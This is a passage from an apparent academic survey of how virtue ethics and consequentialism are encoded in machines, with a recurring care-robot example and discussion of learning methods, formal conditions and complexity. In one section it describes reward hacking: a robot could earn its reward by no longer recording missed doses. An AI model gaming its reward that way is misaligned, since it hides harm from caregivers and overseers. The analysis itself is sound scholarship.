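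Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, apply this view to computers. They conclude that nobody can program practical wisdom into a machine, so it has to come from machine learning, in which a program improves at a task through experience. In one of their examples, an elderly woman boards a full bus. Deciding to offer her a seat is easy, but noticing that there is a decision to make is hard. A passenger looking at a phone would miss it, and so would a program whose designer had not listed "someone needs a seat" among its facts.

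The conclusion that a machine must learn virtue from its own experience is stronger than the argument supports. Aristotle was describing people, who each have to learn for themselves. Once one machine has learned, an engineer can copy its parameters to others, which would then have the disposition without any experience of their own. More plausibly, nobody could work out the parameters by hand, so the first machine would have to learn them by watching people who already have the virtue, or by acting and receiving rewards.

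### Learning from an admired person

Zagzebski's version of virtue ethics, called exemplarism, starts from people instead of definitions. Someone who knows no chemistry can still use the word "water" correctly, by pointing at some water and meaning anything of the same kind. Zagzebski thinks moral words work the same way. People identify honest people through admiration, then learn what "honest" means by studying their traits.

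In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) put this into a formal language called the deontic cognitive event calculus. It extends the event calculus, which Berreby and colleagues also used, with operators for what agents believe, know, perceive, want and intend. For example, B(a, t, φ) means that agent a believes φ at time t. A fluent is a fact that events can start or end, such as "the doctor knows about the missed dose".

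The designer supplies a function μ that gives each fluent a utility at each time. The total utility of an event e at time t, counting effects up to a horizon H, is

ν(e, t) = Σ (y = t+1 to H) [ Σ μ(f, y) for fluents f that e starts − Σ μ(f, y) for fluents f that e ends ]

Suppose a nurse's phone call to the doctor starts a fluent worth 2 at each of the next three moments and ends another worth 1 at each of those moments. The call's total utility is 3 × (2 − 1) = 3.

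The rest of the theory follows in four definitions:

- **Admiration.** Agent a admires agent b's action if a is pleased, a and b are different agents, and a believes that b performed the action and that its total utility is above zero. The logic leaves "pleased" undefined.
- **Exemplar.** Agent b is an exemplar for a if b's actions have triggered a's admiration at least n times.
- **Trait.** A trait is a pair ⟨σ, α⟩, where σ is a type of situation and α a type of action. An agent has the trait if it has done α in at least m situations and σ is their generalization.
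- **Learning.** If a learner has an exemplar and believes that the exemplar has the trait ⟨σ, α⟩, the learner will do α whenever σ holds.

An agent counts as virtuous if at least n others consider it an exemplar, and a virtue is a trait that at least n virtuous agents have. (The formula for a virtue omits the word "virtuous", so taken literally it would include any common habit.)

The program can generalize using anti-unification, which keeps what several expressions share and replaces the differences with a variable. From "Jill likes Jack" and "Jill likes Jim", it produces "Jill likes x". If someone is honest when talking with Jack and when talking with Jill, the method generalizes this to being honest when talking with anyone. It needs only a few examples, which Govindarajulu and colleagues consider important because people often learn virtue from one or two cases, while many successful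 machine learning methods need a great many.

Their demonstration takes place in a market. A seller, a, has two items, x and y. Item x is new and item y is old, and a describes both correctly. A second agent, d, observes this and learns the trait

⟨ d believes that x is true and that saying x has positive total utility; say x ⟩

Here x stands for any statement about an item's condition. The researchers then ask d about a third item, which is old. Their theorem prover takes 3.6 seconds to derive that d will say the item is old.

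The demonstration is narrower than the theory because the software is given the assumption that a is an exemplar for d and does not work out that a deserves admiration. The trait is also an odd kind of honesty, since d tells the truth only when it expects the truth to do some good. In an earlier version, *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) derived a simpler trait, saying whatever is true of the item. That is closer to honesty, but neither trait requires anyone to have asked, so a care robot that applied the simpler one to everything it knew would tell any visitor about the missed dose.

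### Whom the robot would admire

The earlier version also had stricter definitions of a trait and of admiration. An agent had a trait only if it chose the action in a large fraction of the situations where it had alternatives. The later definition counts only how many times the agent did the action, so with m set at ten, a seller who has told the truth to ten customers and lied to a thousand has the trait of honesty.

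The earlier version required an admirable action to have no bad effects, while the later one requires only a positive total. Suppose the care robot watches human carers deal with a resident who refuses his medicine, and measures utility as the change in the sum of the three scores. Compared with doing nothing, sending the full record (A) gains 0.6, promising silence (D) gains 0.5, telling the nurse (C) gains 0.1, and streaming the camera (B) loses 0.1. Under the later definition, the robot could admire a carer for any of these except B. A carer who kept promising silence would become an exemplar, and the robot would learn to keep quiet too. Under the earlier definition, it could admire none of the four, because each one harms at least one value.

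The definition of learning allows the robot to acquire any of its exemplar's traits, not only those that earned the admiration. If the exemplar is a nurse who is wonderful with frightened patients but always leaves medical files open on the desk, the robot acquires both traits. Anti-unification can also generalize too far. A robot that sees the nurse discuss the missed dose with the doctor and with the pharmacist could conclude that it should discuss the dose with anyone. It would avoid this mistake only if its descriptions of both cases included that the listener was treating the resident.

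Govindarajulu and colleagues call their formalization "embryonic" and leave open where the utilities come from. They criticize Hurka's formal theory, which defines virtue as loving good states of affairs and hating bad ones, because it may collapse into consequentialism. But their own learner finds exemplars by adding up the utility of what people do, so the source of those utilities matters.

### Stenseke's virtuous agents

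Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, points out that defining virtues as the traits of virtuous people is also circular. He starts from eudaimonia instead, defining virtues as the dispositions that help an agent achieve whatever counts as flourishing for it. He set out the design in a theoretical paper in 2021 and implemented a version of it the following year.

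The design has six parts, which work in this order:

1. An input network classifies the situation and passes it to the relevant virtue.
2. A virtue network, such as courage, selects an action.
3. The agent performs the action.
4. An outcome network classifies what happened.
5. A eudaimonic reward system evaluates the outcome. The agent's "e-type" is what it strives for, such as praise, and its "e-value" is how much of this it has obtained.
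6. A phronetic learning system, named after practical wisdom, strengthens the virtue that produced the action if the e-value rose and weakens it if the e-value fell.

In mathematical terms, this is a Markov decision process whose reward, Φ, stands for eudaimonia. The agent looks for the policy (a rule that gives an action for each state) with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵗ Φ(sₜ, aₜ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count.

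Stenseke tested a simplified version in BridgeWorld, a simulation with 100 agents that live on a central island and cross bridges to four other islands to find food. On each outward crossing, an agent has a 10 percent chance of falling into the water. Agents can ask one another where the food is, call for help when drowning, and beg for food. Each kind of request goes directly to one virtue, represented by a single number from −1 to 1. Honesty determines whether an agent tells the truth about the food, generosity whether it shares food, and courage whether it attempts a rescue.

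Each accident has a random stream level, S, between −1 and 1, and an agent attempts a rescue if its courage is above S. The program then draws another random number from the same range. If that number is above S, both agents survive, and otherwise both drown. If every number in the range is equally likely, a rescue succeeds with probability (1 − S)/2, so an average of 2 × (1 − S)/2 = 1 − S agents survive an attempt. If nobody attempts a rescue, one of the two survives. An attempt therefore saves lives on average only when S is below 0, and the best level of courage for the population is 0, halfway between cowardice and recklessness.

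This fits Aristotle's mean, but a designer could have calculated the right level of courage with simple algebra. BridgeWorld can therefore show that agents are able to learn a disposition, but not that they need to. Generosity is even cruder, because an agent with generosity above 0 shares its food with whoever begs, even if it is about to starve.

Stenseke compared agents with different e-types. Some also copied the virtues of exemplars, which were agents with the same e-type and a higher e-value. Each figure below is the average death rate from ten runs of 1,000 rounds and is useful only for comparison.

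| What the agents strive for | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no learning) | 2.45 | |
| Their own survival | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise, and avoiding blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| A mixture of selfish and selfless goals | 1.84 | 1.80 |

The agents with mixed goals did best, and exemplars helped them slightly. The selfish agents did worse than agents that learned nothing, and copying one another made them even worse, presumably because the most successful selfish agents never helped. The agents that sought praise did only a little better than agents that learned nothing. Stenseke attributes this to others praising them for reckless rescues and for giving food away, which taught them to sacrifice themselves too readily.

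All the learners used the same learning system. The e-type, which Stenseke chose, determined whether a population looked after its members or let them drown. He also kept the virtues from conflicting by connecting each request to only one of them, and he acknowledges that real cases need more. The case of the resident who refuses his medicine would require care, respect and discretion at once, and a learner built like these would have no way to settle the conflict.

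### Moving the problem into the reward

Berberich and Diepold had already argued that reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the rewards, suits virtue ethics better than it suits rival theories. Aristotle thought people became virtuous by practice, whereas learning has no special place in utilitarianism, even though utilitarians also want to maximize something. A moral reward could come from people's reactions, the program's reflection on its past actions, or the observation of exemplars.

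The obvious objection is that practice makes the robot better at earning its reward, but someone still has to put the ethics into the reward function by deciding what to reward. If the care robot practises on thousands of simulated refusals and its reward is the sum of its scores for safety, autonomy and privacy, it will learn to send the full record, as a consequentialist program with the same weights would do without any practice. No fixed weights would teach it to tell the nurse. It will probably learn to promise silence if the reward is the resident's gratitude, and may well learn to stream the camera feed if the reward is the family's.

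Berberich and Diepold concede that specifying a eudaimonic reward is the major challenge. Instead of writing it by hand, they hope to infer it from the behaviour of exemplars using inverse reinforcement learning. The lives of saints and heroes would provide too little data, mostly about situations unlike ours, so they suggest asking many volunteers to act out modern test cases. They expect awareness of the recording to make the volunteers behave better than usual. That might improve the data, but people who act well for an audience resemble the trader who is honest because it is good for business. As with learned value weights, the same behaviour would also fit many different rewards.

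They also claim that a machine pursuing eudaimonia would not be tempted to stimulate its own reward signal, because eudaimonia is a successful life and not a feeling. But the machine pursues the number its designer uses to represent eudaimonia, and it could maximize that number in a way the designer didn't intend. Stenseke lists this risk, called reward hacking, among the limits of his own approach. If the care robot received a reward for every day without a recorded missed dose, it could earn the reward by no longer recording missed doses.

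Stenseke considers the related charge that his model is "consequentialism in disguise". He answers that outcomes guide the learning, but the agent's character produces the action. This distinction does affect how the program works, because a trained agent doesn't calculate the results of a rescue before attempting it. But it makes less difference to the agent's behavior, since training selects the character that brings in the most reward.

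### Pulling the learner towards a virtuous policy

Another way to train a program is to keep the reward unchanged and penalize departures from a virtuous pattern of behaviour. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022), by Ajay Vishwanath and colleagues, suggested training programs in role-playing games such as *Papers, Please*, where the player is an immigration officer with a family to support and can be tempted by bribes. The program doesn't need to understand immigration or families, but the story helps developers and philosophers interpret its choices.

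Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, describe an experiment in a similar game that used affinity-based reinforcement learning. The designer writes a virtuous prior, π₀, which gives the probability of each action for a virtuous agent. The program then maximizes

J = E[R] − λL

where E[R] is the expected reward, L is the mean squared difference between the program's action probabilities and the prior's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The experimenters varied the probability that the officer would be arrested. As λ increased, the program chose the honest action more often, and with a large λ its behaviour came close to the prior.

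A small calculation shows why. Suppose the officer either acts honestly, with probability p, or takes a bribe, which pays d more on average after allowing for the risk of arrest. If the prior has him act honestly 90 percent of the time, L is (p − 0.9)² and the best policy is

p = 0.9 − d/(2λ)

or 0 if this is negative. With invented values for d and λ, the probability of honesty is:

| λ | Bribe pays 2 more | Bribe pays 4 more |
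|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Ghasemi and Crowley want virtues to be stable habits that survive a change of incentives. In this example, doubling the value of the bribe has little effect when λ is 100, but when λ is 2 it turns a sometimes honest officer into one who always takes bribes. A high λ gives the stability they want, but the officer then learns very little and does almost exactly what the designer wrote in the prior, which includes taking about one bribe in ten forever. The method therefore works best when the designer has already specified the dispositions the machine was meant to learn.

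Ghasemi and Crowley list similar weaknesses, including sensitivity to λ and π₀ and the simplicity of a game with one agent. They suggest changing λ over time and applying the penalty only to selected actions, so that the program can still explore. They also recommend a separate reward for each virtue, so that a designer could choose among learned policies by setting a minimum for each reward. This would allow the care robot to learn to tell the nurse, but the designer would again have to declare thresholds.

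They leave open the more basic worry that reinforcement learning must eventually reduce all ethical guidance to one number. The formula for J already does this by subtracting the penalty for vice from the reward, so a large enough bribe can compensate for any loss of honesty.

### Virtue without looking ahead

If a machine has little time to decide, a learned disposition has an advantage that doesn't depend on Aristotle. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat ethical theories as ways of saving computation. The breadth, b, of an agent's moral model is the number of parties it distinguishes plus the number of relationships between them. Its depth, H, is how many steps ahead the agent predicts. With a limited budget, B, the agent has to satisfy

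αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

where α, β and p are constants. An agent that considers more people can't look as far ahead, and the reverse. Kanwal and colleagues place act utilitarianism at high breadth and moderate depth. They model virtue ethics as a learned policy with very low breadth and a depth of zero, so the agent maps the situation directly to an action. It has done the expensive computation beforehand, during training.

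An agent that predicts zero steps ahead can still take the long run into account. In an example from the same paper, a moderator of an online community can punish two extremists, or punish them along with a third person who connects them to the moderates. An agent that predicts two steps ahead punishes all three, which scores −0.088, against −0.297 for sparing the connector. An agent that predicts ten steps ahead spares the connector, which scores −0.581, against −0.715 for punishing all three, because resentment at the punishment has had time to build up. Sparing the connector is also best in the long run. A policy trained on long-run results could make that choice without predicting anything, as long as the new case resembled those in its training.

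This suits some of the care robot's situations much better than others. If the resident collapses, the robot should call an ambulance immediately. If he refuses a pill, the robot usually has several minutes to predict the consequences and no reason to rely on reflex.

The model leaves out much of virtue. Practical wisdom includes foresight, and a virtuous person often notices more of the people affected than others do. The cost formula doesn't justify low breadth either, because an agent that doesn't look ahead can have more breadth than any other agent with the same budget. Kanwal and colleagues call their versions of the theories caricatures, and their model of virtue is best understood as a model of habit, which is only part of virtue.

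### Virtue profiles for language models

Language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about courage and justice, so a designer might simply tell a model how virtuous to be. *Virtue Profiles and Value-Aligned Actions in Language Model Decision-Making* (Schnell, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested this with Google's Gemma 4 26B. Schnell wrote 40 profiles, each with a score from 1 to 5 for courage, temperance, justice and wisdom, and included one in the prompt.

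The test used 616 scenarios, one for each combination of 56 values, such as honesty or wealth, and 11 settings, such as work or family. The model first stated how much it agreed with the value in that setting. It then chose among six actions, three that expressed the value and three that went against it, each mild, moderate or strong. Schnell repeated each question five times, shuffled the order of the actions, and measured the distance between the stated agreement and the chosen action.

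| Profile | Average distance | Agreement in direction (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.631 | 81.1% |
| Balanced | 1.296 | 80.2% |
| Uneven | 1.756 | 75.2% |
| Low on virtue | 2.036 | 21.5% |

Balanced profiles reduced the distance by 20.5 percent but hardly affected how often the model's words and actions agreed in direction. Schnell concludes that the model's earlier training sets the direction of its choices, while the profile adjusts their strength. The results for low-virtue profiles support part of this conclusion, because the prompt changed the model's stated values far more easily than its actions. With those profiles, the model rejected the value and then chose an action that expressed it in 61.7 percent of scenarios.

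The distance measures consistency, not virtue. Wealth and social power are among the 56 values, and a model that endorses them and acts on them strongly scores well. Schnell also had the model restate its values under every profile, so a profile could reduce the distance by making the model claim less, without improving its actions. Scores around 3 for each virtue worked better than scores of 5. This shows only that moderate profiles made the model's words and actions match, which isn't enough to support Aristotle's idea that virtue is a mean.

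Schnell tested one model at one low randomness setting, and he notes that the model agreed with nearly every value, which makes its stated preferences unreliable. The profiles also give a designer little control. A resident's family could ask for a robot that scores 4 for justice and 3 for courage, but nobody could tell from those scores whether it would put the resident on camera.

### Adaptation against control

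The best argument for learning is that a home keeps changing. One resident wants the nurse to know everything, another is ashamed of needing help, and either may feel differently after a hospital stay. A list of minimums stays the same until someone edits it, while a learner could infer each person's wishes from their reactions. Learning can also help a machine notice that a situation matters, a step that Berberich and Diepold emphasize and that declared thresholds don't address.

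However, people who live with a robot need to know what it will do. Govindarajulu and colleagues suggest that virtuous machines might be easier to understand than others, because a stable trait helps explain and predict behaviour. This holds only if the trait remains stable and people can identify it. Stenseke admits that a large network may be as hard to understand as a human brain. If a robot with such a network streamed the camera, its engineers could inspect millions of numbers and still not know whether it had learned to value safety too much or had mistaken the refusal for an emergency. If the robot used declared minimums instead, they could see at once that the minimum for privacy was too low.

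Some learners are transparent, however. The honesty trait in the market example is a readable formula, and the courage of an agent in BridgeWorld is a single number that anyone can check. These learners are transparent because their worlds are tiny. A designer who wants the robot to recognize embarrassment in a man's voice will probably have to accept a network that nobody can read.

Learning is itself risky because a reinforcement learner has to try unfamiliar actions to find out how good they are. A robot that streams a man's refusal to his family as an experiment has already wronged him. Berberich and Diepold therefore recommend realistic simulations and limits on what a program may try in the real world. But simulated residents behave as their programmers expect, so the robot may learn the programmers' guesses about shame instead of how this man feels.

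Most of these writers recommend a mixture. Stenseke would fix some parts of an agent and let others change, permanently linking a situation to an action where the designer already knows that action is right. Ghasemi and Crowley propose a guard that removes any action that breaks a fixed rule, followed by a component that learns when to switch between a virtue-based policy and a utilitarian one. They haven't tested this design, and because the second component would be learned too, it could be as hard to inspect as the policies it chooses between.

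The guard is the more convincing half of that proposal. For the care robot, it could be a fixed rule against streaming video without consent, both during and after training, while the robot learned when this resident likes a reminder and whom he trusts. A mistake about reminders is annoying but easy to correct, so little is lost by letting the robot learn that for itself. The guard would still need a reliable way to tell whether he had consented. If a learned network makes that judgement, an error could let the robot stream video without his consent despite the rule.

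## Judging whether an encoding captures the theory

In 2024, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek used minimum levels of values to encode virtue, and with Wyner they published a planner that used them to encode consequentialism. The two models score different things, but that difference has little to do with Aristotle's or Bentham's ethics, so a reader would struggle to tell which program encodes which theory if someone deleted the names from both.

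So either the theory's name is only a label, or something other than the formal device makes an encoding count as virtue ethics. Philosophers have argued about a more general version of this puzzle since the 1990s.

### Turning other theories into consequentialism

Consequentializing a moral theory means finding a ranking of outcomes that reproduces its verdicts, so that an act is permitted exactly when no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. In 1993 the philosopher James Dreier described a method for doing this, which builds whatever features of an action are relevant under the theory into the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, avoiding that consequence comes first in a lexicographic ranking.

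This works only if "outcome" covers everything that would be true if the agent acted, including the act itself. Both 2024 models need this broad sense because they can treat two actions differently even if both lead to the same state.

A broad sense of "outcome" is not enough to capture some verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes Abe, who could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. Most people think he shouldn't, even though two broken promises are worse than one. Consequentializers such as Douglas Portmore therefore let the ranking of outcomes differ between agents. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his and the others break theirs. Schroeder similarly explains in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that an absolute ban on lying becomes,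 roughly, the rule that each agent gives infinite negative value to her own lies.

Some philosophers consequentialize other moral theories because they find consequentialism compelling and want a version without its shocking implications. Others, including Dreier, want to show that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant. A third group has practical reasons. Seth Lazar, for example, consequentializes his own non-consequentialist theory so that he can apply decision theory to it when information is imperfect. He needs the ranking of outcomes to reproduce the theory's verdicts, but doesn't claim that it explains why they are correct.

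### Brown's three conditions

If every theory had a consequentialist version, calling an encoding consequentialist would say nothing about it. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories do not. He represents a theory by a function R. When agent i chooses from a set of outcomes A, Rᵢ(A) is the set of outcomes the theory permits. A theory is consequentialist if R always selects the top of exactly one complete ranking of outcomes, the same for every agent. Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

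- **Agent neutrality.** Any two agents facing the same outcomes have the same permissions: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A).
- **No moral dilemmas.** Something is always permitted: Rᵢ(A) is never empty.
- **Dominance.** If x and y are both available in A and in B, and the theory permits x and forbids y in A, then it also forbids y in B.

This kind of dominance is a condition on theories, unlike the dominance between actions that Horty used. Brown illustrates it with a rule that permits any outcome with at least 80 percent of the highest available total well-being. If the totals are 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so the rule permits 100 and forbids 80. If an outcome worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the cut-off falls to 80 and the rule permits 80, although 100 is still available.

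The care robot can violate the condition too. Suppose it accepts any option that scores within 0.4 of the best available score on every value. When all four options are available, it accepts only one, telling the nurse (C). If it can no longer promise silence (D), the best privacy score drops from 0.9 to 0.5, and it also accepts sending the full record (A).

Applying Brown's conditions to the robot's possible rules gives:

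| Rule | Agent neutrality | No dilemmas | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with fixed weights | yes | yes | yes |
| Lexicographic choice by degrees, over the resident's values | yes | yes | yes |
| Lexicographic choice with the agent's own needs first | no | yes | yes |
| Fixed minimums | yes | no | yes |
| Minimums relative to the best available score | yes | no | no |

By Brown's definition, Bench-Capon's ordering is consequentialist when a care robot uses it but not when the ant does, because only the ant has needs of its own to rank. The virtue model with fixed minimums fails the definition only because it can reject every option. If the designer adds a policy for those cases, such as taking the option whose largest shortfall is smallest, the model ranks every passing option above every failing one and sorts the failing ones by shortfall. The model is then consequentialist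 by Brown's definition.

The planner that its designers call consequentialist fails two of the conditions, while the minimums in the virtue model fail one. The planner sets separate minimums for each agent, so two agents can have different permissions over the same outcomes, and it can also reject every plan.

Brown's definition is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another philosopher's proposal that a consequentialist can allow dilemmas by ranking outcomes in a circle, so that each ranks below another. Near-ties produced such a circle earlier, when P, Q and R each lost to another option. Brown excludes circles by requiring rankings to be transitive. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues against Brown and others that a theory with agent-neutral value can include constraints on what each agent does. *The Consequentializing Argument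 Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further than Brown in the opposite direction from Howard, arguing that even Aristotelian virtue ethics can't be turned into a substantive form of consequentialism with the same verdicts.

### The same verdicts for different reasons

Dreier thinks that two theories with the same verdicts in every possible case are one theory in two notations, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. A common reply is that theories also explain their verdicts. Suppose one person thinks acts are right because they produce the most pleasure, and another thinks acts are right because God wills them, and that God, being good, wills the acts that produce the most pleasure. The two agree about every act. But if both became convinced that God wills cruelty, only the second would have to call cruelty right.

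Franz Dietrich and Christian List formalized this difference in *What Matters and How It Matters* (2017). They represent a moral theory by which properties of the options matter in each situation and how sets of those properties rank against one another. The theory permits the options whose relevant properties rank highest. Theories that differ in these respects can still permit the same options, so a theory's verdicts alone don't determine its reasons.

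Dietrich and List also distinguish properties that an option has by itself, such as leaving the resident with a privacy score of 0.5, from properties that depend on the context, such as coming within 0.4 of the best available score. In their classification, a theory has a consequentialist structure if only the first kind of property ever matters. Fixed minimums have that structure whether the designer calls them outcome standards or virtues.

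*Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* accepts that any policy can be rewritten as a utility function, but suggests that the intuitive mark of consequentialism is a utility function that adds up separate pieces of value across space and time. For example, an agent that maximized its lifetime honesty would lie now if that led to enough honesty later. The post's alternative is an agent that promotes honesty honestly. Its utility is the sum of two bounded parts, one for the honesty of its present act and a smaller one for the expected honesty of all its future acts.

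Suppose the first part can reach 1 and the second 0.3. Telling the truth might score 0.9 now and add nothing for the future. A lie that scored 0 now could total at most 0.3, however much honesty it led to. But the agent would prefer a slightly less candid answer to the truth if that answer scored 0.7 now and the full 0.3 for the future, for a total of 1. This scoring captures something about honest people that a lifetime total misses, although the designer still has to supply the honesty ratings and both limits.

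For the 2024 models, the difference in reasons matters most when someone has to revise the numbers. Suppose two designers wrote identical programs with the same minimum for privacy, and a study then found that residents were just as content when their families watched them on camera. A consequentialist designer who had set the minimum to protect residents' contentment should lower it, but a designer who had set it where a discreet carer would draw the line might leave it alone. Nothing in the program shows which designer is right.

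### Checking verdicts

A designer can at least check an encoding against cases where people agree on what the theory implies. Singh did this for Kant with eight tests, such as whether the system can forbid a tired mother from killing her crying children so she can sleep. The underlying logic without Kant's principle passed none, an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two, and hers passed all eight. She used the tests while building her system, though, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than success on tests someone else had written.

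A similar check for virtue would need cases with agreed answers. The MedEthEx case, in which a patient refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, is a candidate, and a robot that always puts safety above autonomy gets it wrong. The case of the resident who refuses medicine is less useful. Suppose everyone agreed that a virtuous carer would tell the nurse only that the resident missed a dose. Virtue thresholds of 0.4 give that answer, as does an ordering that counts only falls below 0.4 as losses. But two consequentialist encodings, maximin and a utility function that heavily penalizes low scores, also give it. The case would therefore rule out a sum with fixed weights but couldn't show which of the remaining encodings captured virtue.

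### Checking reasons and excuses

An honest trader and a calculating one can behave identically for years, so a test for virtue has to examine reasons as well as behavior. An evaluator can easily test a program's stated reason by removing it and checking whether the decision changes.

The robot with minimums for care, respect and discretion says that it told the nurse instead of sending the full record because sending it would be indiscreet. This explanation is accurate. If the designer deletes discretion, the minimum for privacy falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the full record passes, and with equal weights the robot sends it. The robot also says that it didn't stream the camera because that would be disrespectful. If the designer deletes respect, the robot still doesn't stream, because streaming fails on discretion too. A careful explanation would give both reasons, since either was enough to rule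 out streaming.

With a weighted sum, the designer can remove privacy as a reason by setting its weight to zero and running the program again, but the answer depends on the other weights. With an ordering, the designer can remove the argument based on privacy. Some programs don't represent the relevant reason, so the designer can't remove it. Morgan and Wyner describe a model for allocating school places that aims at educational equality but represents only facts such as a pupil's grades or disability. The model may serve equality well, but its output couldn't include equality as a reason. Learned policies often have the same problem.

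Bench-Capon thinks reasons are particularly important when a decision turns out badly. He argues that a ranking of values is then a better reason to give than "I maximised my expected utility". His argument depends on the difference between an explanation, which tells people how the decision came about, and an excuse, which they can use to judge the agent. People rarely accept "I obeyed my rules", which is the tax avoider's defence. They often express their own excuses as preferences between values, so he expects them to understand and evaluate a program's excuse more easily if it takes the same form.

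He supports the claim with examples, chiefly the chess program that put its own record above its team's, and reports no experiment. Researchers could test it by showing everyone the same bad decision with different explanations, then asking what went wrong and whether the robot should be excused. If the decisions differed, the test would measure people's opinions of the decisions. The test should also include misleading excuses, because an excuse that people like is an improvement only if it also helps them find the fault. For example, people might accept "I put his safety first" because it sounds caring, even from a robot that had streamed the video for a gain of 0.1 in safety.

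### Changing the case

Virtue is supposed to be stable, so another check is to change the incentives. If the profit from a lie doubles, an honest trader still tells the truth. A weighted sum fails this check whenever the profit can grow without limit. An ordering that puts honesty first and a minimum for honesty both pass. This is an advantage of both encodings of virtue, though a consequentialist can also give honesty absolute priority. A policy trained with a penalty for departing from virtuous behaviour passes only if the penalty is large compared with the profit from lying.

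An encoding should respond to changes that matter morally. Suppose the robot promised the resident yesterday that it would tell nobody, and today's four options have the same scores as before. A trustworthy person would at least hesitate, but the thresholds still select C, and the weighted sum and the ordering also ignore the promise unless the designer adds it to the model. A consequentialist can add it by counting the broken promise as part of the outcome, so every good encoding needs sensitivity to history, and having it doesn't distinguish virtue ethics from consequentialism.

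Motive is harder to include. Singh compares a lie with a joke, both of which involve knowingly saying something false. Her system forbids lying and permits joking because it records the goal along with the circumstances and the act, and only the liar's goal requires someone to believe the falsehood. Similarly, the robot might tell the nurse in order to protect the resident, or in order to get him moved to another home. The thresholds can't distinguish these unless the purpose changes a score. Bench-Capon's arguments contain a goal and a value, so a record of the decision would show whether the robot acted for safety or for the convenience of the staff.

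That is still only a record of purpose, which would not satisfy a virtue ethicist such as Slote, who judges acts by the agent's actual motives. However, Bench-Capon never claims that his weakly ethical agent has motives.

### How much computation the theories require

An encoding can also be faithful on paper and impossible to run. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, classifies moral problems by how quickly the work grows as they get larger. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some power of its size, such as n or n². Several classes matter here:

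- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in this way.
- NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in this way. Most computer scientists believe that it can't always find one as quickly.
- NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP. Those that are also in NP are NP-complete.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a tractable amount of memory, even if the time is enormous.

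Stenseke's introductory example is a salad bar. Picking every ingredient that tastes good by itself takes one check per ingredient. But ingredients can clash, and finding the best combination may mean considering all 2ⁿ − 1 of them. Thirty ingredients make more than a billion salads, which would take 34 years at one per second. At a billion per second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 about 37 years. (The paper gives 37 billion years for the last figure, which seems to be a slip.)

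The robot can easily choose among its four options under any rule. But suppose it could disclose any combination of 30 facts about the resident, each of which adds a fixed amount to safety and takes a fixed amount from privacy. A weighted sum is still easy to maximize, because the robot can consider each fact separately and disclose it if the weighted gain in safety exceeds the weighted loss in privacy. An ordering that puts safety first is also easy to apply, because the robot discloses every fact that makes the resident safer, however much privacy he loses.

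Thresholds are harder, because the robot has to find a set of facts that raises safety from 0.2 to at least 0.4 without lowering privacy from 0.6 to below 0.4. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which asks whether someone can pack enough value into a bag without exceeding its weight limit, and it is NP-complete. Standard methods solve it quickly when there are few values and the scores have only two decimal places, so a real robot might manage. Still, finding a good enough option isn't always easier than finding the best one. If the facts interact, as when a drug and a doctor's name together reveal an illness, all three rules can require searching through the combinations.

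Stenseke finds that most of the problems he analyses are intractable. For consequentialism, he attributes this to the number of possible plans, to reasoning about uncertain causes, and to changing environments that the agent sees only in part. Standard results in computer science suggest how hard such problems can be. Calculating exact probabilities in a causal network is NP-hard in general, and deciding whether a STRIPS planner can reach its goal is PSPACE-complete. For an agent that sees only part of its world and plans without a time limit, finding the best plan is undecidable in general.

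For virtue ethics, Stenseke looks at learning, which is also computationally hard in the worst case. For example, deciding whether a neural network with just three units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. Encoding virtue as an ordering or as thresholds avoids the computation needed for learning, but it still requires forecasts, so it shares much of the consequentialist's difficulty.

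Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but these results describe the worst case, and engineers still routinely train large networks successfully. The results do mean that a designer usually has to settle for approximations. When an approximate program gives the wrong verdict, the encoding may be unfaithful to the theory, or the program may have stopped searching too soon. Running the same rule on a small case, where the program can examine every option, helps to show which is the cause.

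### How researchers evaluate these systems

Stenseke also complains that machine ethics has no benchmarks for comparing different ethical systems, so researchers evaluate each one only under the conditions of its own experiment. Morgan and Wyner describe a similar situation in their review of research on reasoning with values. They kept 57 articles from an initial 399 search results and workshop papers. Bench-Capon and Zurek each wrote or co-wrote eight of the 57, so the two sides of the dispute over virtue account for a substantial share of the field.

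By the review's count, 36 of its 57 articles represent values as states or objects, twelve use functions, and four use numerical weights, with a few articles in more than one group. Another four build values into a system's behaviour without representing them. Sixteen discuss dialogue between agents. The most common limitation is complexity, which Morgan and Wyner excuse where researchers only want to study how the reasoning works, since such a model need not run in real time. The second most common is limited generalisability. Articles often present an abstract framework with a small example, such as a farmer who has to get a chicken, a dog and some seeds across a river, and leave the framework's usefulness to future work.

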